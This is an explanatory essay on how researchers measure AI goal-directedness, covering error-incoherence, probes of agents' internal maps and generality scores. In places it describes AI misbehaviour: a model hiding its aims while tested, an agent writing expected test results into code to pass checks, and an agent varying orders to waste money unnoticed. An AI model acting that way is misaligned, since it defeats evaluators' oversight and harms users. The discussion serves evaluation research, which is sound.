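Bias is the gap between an agent's average result and the right one. Variance is how widely its runs scatter around that average. Suppose a shop needs 100 boxes. One agent orders 120 in every run, and another orders 80 in half its runs and 120 in the other half. Both are always wrong by 20, so both have an average squared error of 400. The first agent's average order is 120, so all its error is bias, while the second agent's average order is 100, so all its error is variance.

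Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions i in a test:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

The first agent scores 0 and the second scores 1. An agent that ordered 99 or 101 boxes with equal probability would also score 1, because the ratio measures the share of the error that comes from inconsistency, regardless of the error's size.

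Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and took at least 30 samples per question. For multiple-choice questions, they put ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and drew three answers with each set. Averages over a whole benchmark stabilized at around 30 samples, though estimates for single questions may not have. Too few runs make a model look more consistent than it is. On a pass-or-fail test, estimates of the variance from five runs are too low by a fifth on average, and those from 30 runs by a thirtieth.

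For multiple-choice questions, the researchers compared the probability a model gave each option with the correct answer. Their main results use a logarithmic measure of the difference. The table uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences, because it showed the same patterns and is easier to calculate by hand. The example question has four options, and A is correct.

| Answers over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
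|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C and D equally often | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| All four equally often | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| A in 80% of runs, B in 20% | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

The model in the last row makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong, yet it has a higher error-incoherence than a model that guesses at random. This is because variance includes switching between the right answer and a wrong one, as well as switching among wrong answers. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model's errors are consistent with each other should therefore also count how often two failed runs give the same wrong answer.

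### Longer reasoning and more actions

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025. They sorted the questions in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by each model's average reasoning length. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length. The rise was nearly identical across Qwen3 models of every size, although the larger ones answered more questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models could state a probability for each option, so they could express doubt instead of picking a different answer each time.

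On SWE-bench, each agent attempted each of 500 repairs 30 times, and the researchers recorded which automatic tests the repaired program passed. Error-incoherence rose with the number of actions the agent took.

The safety questions covered topics such as self-preservation and whether models would accept changes to their training objectives. Longer reasoning again went with higher error-incoherence, though some of these results were noisy. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two opposed answers from one sample to the next. The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set. They also let the models reply freely, without answer options, which left no correct answer from which to measure bias. They instead turned each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and measured how widely the lists varied. This variation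 also generally grew with the length of reasoning.

### The effect of the pass rate

Error-incoherence can also rise simply because a model improves. Take one pass-or-fail test and score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. If the model passes with probability p, its average score is p and the target is 1, which gives

$$\text{error} = 1-p,\qquad \text{bias}^2 = (1-p)^2,\qquad \text{variance} = p(1-p)$$

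Dividing the variance by the error gives p, so error-incoherence on a single test is just the pass rate, as long as the model sometimes fails.

| Pass rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.36 |

When a model's pass rate improves from 20 to 80 per cent, its error-incoherence quadruples, even though its variance is unchanged. The last column shows an alternative score from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The score is (2p − 1)², where p is the pass rate, so it is 1 for an agent that always passes or always fails and 0 for one that does each half the time. It is the same at pass rates of 0.2 and 0.8, so this improvement does not register as greater inconsistency.

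Across many tests, error-incoherence is more informative than the average pass rate. Suppose two agents each pass half of all attempts. One always passes the same half of the tests and always fails the rest, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other has a 50% chance of passing each test on any attempt, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. This is the highest value possible for an agent with that average pass rate, because error-incoherence can never exceed the average pass rate. Evaluators should report the two figures together.

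Real agents fall between these extremes. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, on each of 32 coding scenarios. The model passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. If it had passed each of those 16 in 60 per cent of runs, its average pass rate would be 0.77 and its error-incoherence 0.52. Nearly all its failures would then be on scenarios it sometimes passed.

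This arithmetic does not account for the main result of Hägele and colleagues, that error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer. Models generally did worse on the questions they reasoned about for longest, and a lower pass rate would by itself reduce error-incoherence. The exception is o3-mini on SWE-bench, which completed more tasks when it took more actions. It also had the steepest rise in error-incoherence of any model on that benchmark, so its higher completion rate may account for part of that rise.

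In a second comparison, the researchers split a model's runs on each task at the median number of actions. On SWE-bench, the longer and shorter runs had similar scores, but the longer runs had clearly higher error-incoherence. The same happened on GPQA when they split the answers by length of reasoning. This is the study's best evidence that long runs are associated with inconsistent failure, because neither task difficulty nor a difference in average success explains the result.

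The study does not show that length causes inconsistency. An agent may take many actions because an early step went wrong and it then tried several repairs. The researchers also stopped any SWE-bench run that reached 250 messages or an hour and scored the program as unchanged, so some of the scatter among long runs may come from runs that hit the limit. Another critic of the study suggested that a longer argument can make more of the answer options look plausible. In that case the pattern would depend on the questions as much as on the models.

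### Larger models

If more capable models are less consistent, error-incoherence should rise with model size when the questions stay the same. Hägele and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, by sorting the questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions and tended to rise, though noisily, on the hardest. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions and so made up more of the remaining error. Error-incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions also trended upwards with size for Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3.

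The fall in error-incoherence on easy questions may also be weak evidence about goals. The researchers assumed that the benchmarks contained no wrong answer keys. Suppose 2 of 100 easy questions have the wrong key, so that a good model "fails" them every time. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a small model that gets the other 98 right in 80 per cent of runs has an error-incoherence of 0.73. A large model that gets them right in 99 per cent of runs has 0.33. Its errors look more systematic only because it makes so few real mistakes that the two faulty questions account for most of its error.

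Size had its clearest effect in an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to copy the steps of a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions. They then ran each network by itself for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. They concluded that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

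That conclusion depends on what variance means in this task. The networks always chose their most probable output, so the variance came from the different starting points, not random choices. In a one-dimensional version with the lowest point at 0, a network that always covers 90 per cent of the distance to it would stop at 1 when started from 10, and at −1 when started from −10. The average end point is 0, so bias is zero and error-incoherence is 1, although both runs headed steadily for the same target. The measure can therefore label an optimiser incoherent when it consistently pursues one goal but falls short of it.

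Hägele and colleagues' revised summary describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and calls the effect of long tasks their most robust finding. Results from newer models give some support to the idea that larger models are not more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times each on general-assistant and customer-service tasks. Outcome consistency remained low for all of them, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. Their consistency scores also cover the agent's steps and costs, which could vary even if the agent pursued the same goal each time.

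### Averaging over several runs

Combining several attempts reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaging the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size. If a single answer has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, its error-incoherence is 0.75. Averaging three answers reduces the variance to 0.1 and the error-incoherence to 0.5. Averaging 30 reduces the variance to 0.01 and the error-incoherence to about 0.09.

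This helps less with agents that act in the world, since an agent usually cannot undo a sent email or a deleted file and try again. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget also lowered error-incoherence slightly, except in Claude Sonnet 4. The effect was much smaller than the difference between a model's shorter and longer answers to the same question.

Combining runs also shows how much of an agent's error is inconsistent, which on some tasks is very little. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching through several documents. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. An early wrong step often committed the agent to a wrong answer, and the agent tended to repeat that step in other runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 61 per cent of its errors on questions where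 it followed at most two different sequences of actions in ten runs, compared with 25 per cent for the less accurate Llama 3.1 70B.

Mehta (2026), in *Consistency Amplifies*, found something similar on SWE-bench, where 71 per cent of Claude's failures came from misreading the task the same way in every run. These results count against the broad claim that capable agents mostly fail at random. They are still compatible with error-incoherence rising with task length, because a model's errors can be mostly systematic and yet become less so on longer tasks.

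### The survey of intelligence and coherence

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) explored the idea behind *The Hot Mess of AI* before co-writing that paper. He recruited 14 scientists with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning, some of whom drew up a list of 60 organisms, well-known people, institutions and machine learning models. Five raters then ranked the list by intelligence and six ranked it by coherence, which the instructions explained partly as how well a single fixed utility function accounts for the entity's behaviour. Nobody ranked both, and the raters did not know the hypothesis. Within living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence.

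Sohl-Dickstein presents this as a pilot study. The few raters had similar training and knew him personally. They broadly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, which suggests that they understood the question differently. People may also find the plans of an intelligent creature harder to follow. In one of his examples, a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so only because observers understand fewer of its actions.

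The instructions also conflated having a single simple goal with having goals that don't undermine each other. Someone with a career, a family and a passion for chess is a poor fit for a single simple goal, but may pursue all three without any of them undermining the others. A participant in a discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical essay about the later study, argued that the survey had made this mistake. The 2026 paper inverts the coherence rankings and presents them as error-incoherence, although the survey did not measure errors. The rankings are evidence of how 11 people saw coherence in 2023, and are a poor basis for predicting how current agents fail.

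### Goals behind inconsistent answers

The same essay objects that the study's definition of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. In its example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence close to 1 because nearly all of its error is variance, but it makes so few errors that it could pursue a goal extremely effectively. One of the study's co-authors replied in the discussion that the term had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for AI safety.

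Inconsistent behaviour can be the best way to reach a goal. Another participant pointed to games in which the best strategy is to choose at random, such as rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses. The agent that orders 80 or 120 boxes could be a similar case. If it wanted to waste the shop's money, alternating between too few and too many would serve that goal and might hide it from a manager who checked only the average. Its errors in the number of boxes are all variance, but it might lose the same amount of money in every run. An evaluator therefore has to compare runs on the outcome that the suspected goal concerns, just as MEG requires a choice of outcome.

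A further problem, the essay argues, is that a model that hides its aims could look friendly but error-prone for as long as it was being tested. Its failures during the test would then be ordinary mistakes, and their inconsistency would be no evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

A participant who defended the study reasonably replied that a competent agent with a fixed wrong goal would usually choose the best action for that goal, and so fail in the same way each time, unless random choice served the goal better. If so, high variance is some evidence against such a goal. The evidence is stronger when the agent had a real opportunity to pursue the goal, recognized it, and had no reason to disguise what it was doing. Most science questions offer no such opportunity.

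### Consistent errors without a goal

Low error-incoherence doesn't prove that a goal exists either. The essay notes that a broken model would count as highly coherent if it always gave the same answer. It also objects that the small networks in the artificial task had high bias because they lacked ability, not because they preferred some other target.

*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) gives a real example from vision models. In one test, six models had to follow paths in an image and report a sequence of eight colours, and each model saw 300 images three times. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 41.7 per cent of the time for Kimi-K3 and 74.3 per cent for GLM-4.6V, with the other four models in between. This much agreement is very unlikely to be chance, because so many sequences are possible. But it is not evidence that the models had a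 goal of reporting those colours, since they were probably misreading the same crossing in the same way.

Marking can also make correct answers look like consistent errors. Mehta checked the hard questions on which models had taken consistent steps to an answer marked wrong, and found that about 30 per cent of those answers were correct but worded differently from the key. For example, one model had written "Pasek and Paul" where the key had "Pasek & Paul".

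An evaluator can find out whether a repeated error serves a goal by changing the situation. Suppose an agent instructed to book the cheapest flight instead books a more expensive one from one particular airline in 28 of 30 runs. That airline comes first in the search results, so the evaluator moves it to the bottom and repeats the runs. If the agent still books that airline, it favours the airline. If it books whatever is now at the top, it has a habit of taking the first result. Error-incoherence would be low in both cases, so the evaluator needs the second set of runs to tell them apart.

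### Goals that training got wrong

Bias in the study means distance from an answer the researchers specified, such as the listed answer to a science question. Hägele and colleagues divide it into two parts. The first is the gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded, and the second is the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, so the experiments did not test misspecified objectives. They also expect the second gap to dominate the error of very capable models when their training objectives are poor, because variance and the first gap would both approach zero.

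This leaves out one of the most plausible ways for an agent to acquire a consistent wrong goal, one that may explain GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's evaluation. The study's measure would miss such a goal if the evaluator checked only the tests the agent had learned to exploit.

Suppose an agent passes the visible tests in all 30 runs, but its program works for real users in only six. On the visible tests, its error is zero and its error-incoherence is undefined. When the runs are scored on whether the program works, the pass rate and error-incoherence are both 0.2. If the agent wrote the expected test results directly into the program in all 24 failed runs, the failures suggest a consistent wrong goal. To detect this pattern, the evaluator needs a check of the intended outcome that the agent cannot exploit, and a record of how each failed run went wrong.

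## Checking behaviour against the model's internal representations

A coding agent that wants its program to work and one that only wants to pass the tests may write the same code if the tests are good. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a well-known example from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had always earned the same reward, so the agent's success in training could not show which one it had learned to pursue.

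Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the same actions are optimal for two goals in every training environment, and the training method may produce any agent that performs optimally there, then it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

Testing an agent in more environments separates some goals, but only if the evaluator knows something about how well the agent plans. A chess player who loses every game may be trying to lose and choosing the best moves for losing, or trying to win and always choosing the worst moves. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that any behaviour is compatible with any goal, given a suitable way of planning. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because pursuing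 a goal well is about as simple an explanation as pursuing the opposite goal by always choosing the worst action. Their paper is about human preferences, but the argument applies to any agent. This is another reason to measure ability separately, as Everitt and colleagues do.

False beliefs cause a similar problem. An agent that walks into a dead end may not be trying to reach the exit, or it may believe that the exit is there.

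### How far behaviour constrains predictions

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated what an observer can predict about an agent's choices in a new environment from its behaviour in a familiar one. Their main results rest on three assumptions that favour the observer:

- The agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world, and chooses whatever that model predicts will give the highest average utility.
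- The observer can see how much utility each outcome gives the agent.
- The agent's model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the familiar environment. The authors call this grounding.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and the outcome also depends on blood pressure. A hospital then wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two causal models fit the original data exactly, and the table shows the recovery rates that each predicts.

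| | Treatment A | Treatment B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% | B |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

The models can disagree because unobserved factors such as fitness affect both blood pressure and recovery. Patients who reach a certain blood pressure naturally may therefore recover differently from those who reach it with a drug. An observer who has seen only the original patients doesn't know which model the AI has learned.

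The data still set limits. If the AI sees nothing else about the patient, the recovery rate it expects after the change must lie in this range:

$$P(y,z) \;\le\; \text{expected recovery rate} \;\le\; P(y,z) + 1 - P(z)$$

P(z) is the share of original patients who already had the new blood pressure, and P(y, z) is the share who had it and also recovered. The AI could believe that none of the remaining patients would recover at that blood pressure, or that all of them would. In the example P(z) is 0.4, so the AI could believe that the recovery rate is anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent for A and from 40 to 100 per cent for B. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

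If 90 per cent of the original patients already had the new blood pressure, and A had cured 40 per cent of them and B 80 per cent, the ranges would be 36 to 46 per cent for A and 72 to 82 per cent for B, so the observer could be certain that the AI would choose B. Behaviour in familiar conditions is therefore a better guide to behaviour in new conditions when the two are similar. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that something has changed and nobody specifies how, an observer cannot rule out any decision, however much of the agent's earlier behaviour they have seen.

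The prediction gets even harder if the observer doesn't know the agent's goal. The limits widen somewhat when the agent pursues a substitute that is closely correlated with recovery, and they disappear when the observer knows nothing about how the substitute relates to recovery.

These results apply to predictions made without a test. An evaluator who can simulate patients on the second drug can see what the AI chooses, as the CoinRun researchers did by moving the coin. The limits matter most in situations that evaluators can't reproduce or haven't thought of, where it would help to know what the agent represents internally.

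### Grid worlds with useful and useless keys

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, and examines its internal activity. The researchers instructed the model to reach a goal on a grid in as few steps as possible. At each step, the model received a text map showing the walls, the goal and its own position. It reasoned briefly in writing, then moved one cell up, down, left or right.

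The grids came in five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six densities of wall, from an open floor to a maze without loops. For each combination the researchers generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each. They counted a move as correct if it lay on a shortest route. Accuracy fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent on open floors to 66.6 per cent in the densest mazes.

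They also mirrored the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, flipped them along the diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference across 300 pairs of grids, so the model was probably not relying on a habit such as heading for the bottom right corner.

Three further tests involved keys:

| Grid | Reached the goal | Correct moves | Collected the key |
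|---|---|---|---|
| A key opens a door on the way to the goal | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| A key, but no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17% |
| Two equally short routes, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes without the key | 75.5% | 74.3% | – |

The model solved every maze in which it needed the key. When the key was useless, the model still collected it in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. However, only about 3 per cent of all moves were non-optimal, and some of those would bring the model closer to the key by chance.

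Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the assigned goal. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained how keys and doors work and stressed, under the word "Important", that the agent must pick up the key before opening the door. An evaluator could test this by calling the object a lamp, or by leaving out the explanation when there is no door. If the detours stopped, a misreading of the instructions would be a better explanation than a competing goal.

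### Reading the model's map

The researchers used probes to investigate what the model represented. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a particular piece of information from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers record activations in many situations where they already know that information, train the probe on some of the activations and test it on the rest.

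Arghal and colleagues gave a probe the activations from the last three tokens before the model began to reason, together with the coordinates of one cell. The probe classified the cell as the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every cell produced a decoded map of the grid. A small neural network used as the probe classified 69 to 75 per cent of cells correctly, depending on grid size. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, classified 20 to 39 per cent correctly.

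The decoded maps were blurred. In the largest grids, the probe correctly labelled the goal's cell 87 per cent of the time, but it labelled about a dozen cells per grid as the goal. Arghal and colleagues' conference poster shows that when the researchers kept only the most likely cell, that cell was often not the goal.

| Grid size | Agent located exactly | Goal located exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 83% | 80% |
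| 9 by 9 | 45% | 52% |
| 11 by 11 | 42% | 37% |
| 13 by 13 | 27% | 40% |
| 15 by 15 | 40% | 20% |

The errors were small, however. Even in the largest grids, the decoded positions were on average less than two steps from the true ones.

The researchers then trained probes on the last three tokens after the model had finished reasoning. They also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once.

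| Information | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All cells in an 11 by 11 grid | 75% | 60% |
| The agent's cell | 85% | 55% |
| The goal's cell | 83% | 56% |
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

After reasoning, the activations contained less readable information about the grid and more about the next move. Longer plans were easier to read before reasoning than after, but even then not reliably. The decoder predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases. Random guessing would succeed in about 0.1 per cent, but a decoder could beat that just by learning that an agent crossing open floor often repeats the same move.

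In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same loss of spatial information when they tested GPT-OSS-20B in a grid with a key and a locked door. Their probe located the agent exactly in 34.8 per cent of cases before reasoning and 13.1 per cent afterwards. The probe examined only three tokens, and the model could still read the agent's position from the map in its prompt, so the drop doesn't show that the model no longer had access to that position.

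### Mistakes and mistaken beliefs

An evaluator can use a decoded map to check whether a wrong move would have been right if the map were accurate. Arghal and colleagues found that 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on its decoded maps. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded map. They conclude that inaccurate internal representations, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, can explain a substantial share of the failures.

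Their figures also support a less favourable reading. Out of every 1,000 moves in the largest grids, about 213 were wrong in the real grid, and 128 of those were right on the decoded map. About 215 were wrong on the decoded map, and 131 of those were right in the real grid. If the model had been acting on the decoded map, its moves should have fitted that map better than the real grid. They fitted both about equally well in the largest grids, and in the smallest they fitted the real grid better (97.3 per cent, against 90.1 per cent for the decoded map).

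Some wrong moves would also match an inaccurate map by chance. This is more likely on an open floor, where two of the four possible moves are on a shortest route if the goal is diagonally ahead, than in a maze, where usually only one is. Consistent with this, the decoded maps accounted for 88.4 per cent of mistakes in nearly open grids but only 37.4 per cent in the densest mazes. A useful control would shift the agent and the goal at random by as much as the probe typically misplaced them, then count how many mistakes the shifted maps explain. Only mistakes explained by the decoded maps beyond that number would be evidence of false beliefs.

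Okcu and colleagues measured the fit differently. They inferred from the model's choices how much it valued each position, then calculated how much value it lost by not taking the best move given its decoded beliefs. The average loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, even though the decoded beliefs had become vaguer. Reasoning seemed to make the model's moves fit its beliefs better. The measure is rough, because the inferred values predicted only 45.2 per cent of moves in new positions after reasoning. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway, which a false belief can't explain.

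### Whether the model uses the information

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) cites the concern that a more complex probe may infer features the network doesn't use. That concern applies to the grid maps, which the linear probe could barely decode.

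Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing the representation and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere and a different move was best. Replacing them in one layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, while replacing them in every layer always did. However, replacing the activations for the whole map in every layer comes close to showing the model a different grid.

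Okcu and colleagues had similar difficulty. Pushing the activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size did. Changing the model's written reasoning worked much better. When they added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to that move every time its original preference was below 70 per cent, and in 62.5 per cent of cases even when the preference was 95 per cent or more. The failed edits mean that the decoded map correlates with behaviour but hasn't been shown to influence it. The model may still use the information, which may be spread over many layers.

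Programming tasks provide better causal evidence. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B a list of two to four operations to program in order, such as checking whether a list contains a palindrome. They identified 122 attention heads, components that move information between tokens, whose output represented the next operation. When they took this output from three tokens before the code for an operation began and fed it into a separate run of the model, the model could describe the operation in words more than 90 per cent of the time. When they transplanted the output from a Python program into a C++ program, the model usually wrote the same operation in C++. The representation therefore specified the operation rather than the code for carrying it out.

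The model also appeared to keep to an operation by repeatedly rereading the instructions and comparing them with the code written so far. When a larger set of 250 heads read a different task description partway through, the model switched to the operation listed there about 94 per cent of the time. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the representation than a probe can provide. However, the representation concerned the next step of a task that the prompt spelled out, and it doesn't show how strongly the model pursues that step. Sen Sharma and colleagues note that models of this size don't reliably keep to a goal when they meet unexpected obstacles.

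### Classifying goal-directedness from activations

Xu and Rivera tried to read goal-directedness itself from activations. As described earlier, their classifier could distinguish copies of LLaMA-2-7B trained on every token of worked mathematics problems from copies trained on only one or ten tokens per problem. Even when they trained the classifier only on ten-token and fully trained copies, it ranked the one-token copies as the most sparsely trained. Changing the random seed made a negligible difference.

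Something other than goal-directedness could explain this result. A copy that learns from one token per problem receives far less information than one that learns from every token, so the classifier may have detected how much each copy had learned. The paper also describes the sparse training inconsistently, as using random tokens in one place and the last tokens in another. If it used the last tokens, the sparse copies trained mainly on the ends of solutions, so their training differed in content as well as sparsity. To check whether the score measures goal pursuit, an evaluator would have to show that copies with higher scores also persist longer or use more of their ability on a separate task. Rajcic and Søgaard object more generally that such a classifier depends on which examples of goal-directed systems researchers choose for its training.

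None of these studies shows whether broader models have clearer or stronger internal goals. The grid studies tested one small model on one kind of task, and a probe trained to find walls and goals in a grid can't be used when the same model writes an email. Arghal and colleagues had to leave out grids with hidden cells because GPT-OSS-20B and the much stronger GPT-5.1 both kept returning to known dead ends. The attention heads in the programming study partly carried over to other tasks. They let the model name the rule behind a set of examples in an average of 36.2 per cent of cases across 39 tasks, with more than 80 per cent for opposites and less than 20 per cent for translation into Spanish. To compare models of different breadth, researchers would need a readout that works about equally well on every kind of task. Otherwise, a model could appear to lack a goal only because the readout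 failed.

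## Measuring task breadth

To find out whether broader models pursue goals more strongly, an evaluator also needs a breadth score that isn't just a measure of average ability. Suppose two models take tests in ten domains, such as law, geometry and cookery. The specialist scores 0.9 in five domains and 0.1 in the other five, while the all-rounder scores 0.5 in all ten. Both average 0.5, so the average doesn't distinguish them. Legg and Hutter's weighted sum has a similar limitation.

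### The effect of the pass mark

A simple alternative is to count the domains in which a model performs well enough to meet a chosen target, though the count depends on the target. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite a definition of this kind by Morris and colleagues, who in 2024 described generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance.

| Pass mark | Domains the specialist passes | Domains the all-rounder passes |
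|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.6 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

With a pass mark of 0.4, the all-rounder looks twice as broad as the specialist, but with 0.6 it passes no tasks at all. Morris and colleagues define their targets by comparison with skilled adults. A "Competent" system has to match the median on most tasks, and an "Expert" one has to reach the 90th percentile. This gives each pass mark a meaning but doesn't show which one to use, so it is safer to report the count for a range of pass marks. The specialist's count drops to five just above 0.1 and stays there up to 0.9, while the all-rounder's stays at ten up to 0.5 and then drops to zero.

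The count also depends on how the evaluator divides tasks into domains. If the specialist's five strong domains are all branches of mathematics, merging them changes its result from five out of ten domains to one out of six.

### Capability and generality

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, proposed a measure that needs neither a pass mark nor a list of domains. It requires a difficulty for each task instead, such as the number of objects to remember. If ψ(h) is the share of tasks of difficulty h that an agent solves, then

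$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh, \qquad S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

Ψ is the agent's capability, the area under its curve of success against difficulty. Γ is its generality, and S is the spread of its successes. The spread is zero if the agent solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, and grows if the agent fails easy tasks while solving harder ones.

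Suppose the tasks in every domain are spread evenly in difficulty from 0 to 10. The all-rounder solves everything up to difficulty 5. The specialist solves everything up to 9 in its strong domains and up to 1 in its weak ones. A third model, the erratic all-rounder, solves half the tasks at every difficulty in every domain.

| Model | Capability Ψ | Spread S | Generality Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-rounder | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
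| Specialist | 5 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Erratic all-rounder | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |

For the specialist, the integral in the formula for S is 20.5, so the spread is √(41 − 25) = 4. Because generality can be infinite, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also define a normalised version that runs from −1 to 1. The all-rounder scores 1 and the erratic all-rounder scores 0. Agents that do better on hard tasks than on easy ones score below 0.

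The erratic all-rounder gets a lower generality score than the specialist, even though it performs equally well across all domains. A low score can therefore reflect either gaps between domains or unreliable performance within them. An evaluator can tell which by plotting a separate curve for each domain.

Taking item difficulty into account can reverse a judgement of generality based on scores alone. In an example from the paper, two agents both average 0.625 on six tasks. Judged by scores, the first looks more general because it scores above zero on every task, while the second scores zero on two. Once difficulty is considered, the second looks more general because it solves the easy items consistently and fails on harder ones, while the first fails every item from one of four domains, however easy.

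Experiments confirmed that capability and generality can differ. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people and 12 computer systems on puzzles that ask for the next or missing letter in a series. Two programs designed around arithmetic progressions had high capability but lower generality than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that fitted their pattern and failed on simple ones that didn't. Among 496 people solving mazes, the correlation between capability and normalised generality was only 0.03. In the other tests the correlation ranged from −0.32 to 0.92, so an evaluator can't infer either capability or generality from the other.

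These results depend on how the evaluator defines difficulty. For the same set of programs that classify iris flowers, one definition gave a correlation of −0.32 and another gave 0.11. The measure also covers only the tasks in the test. A chess program tested only on chess problems could have almost perfect generality, so the evaluator still has to choose a wide range of tasks.

### Graded levels of generality

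Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale is coarser, but it takes the range of tasks into account directly.

| Level | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| G.0 | Nothing in any domain |
| G.1 | One specific task |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different cognitive abilities |
| G.4 | Tasks in most human cognitive domains |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks |

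They rate autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect an environment) and goal complexity separately. The next table gives their ratings of four systems on a scale from 0 to 5.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

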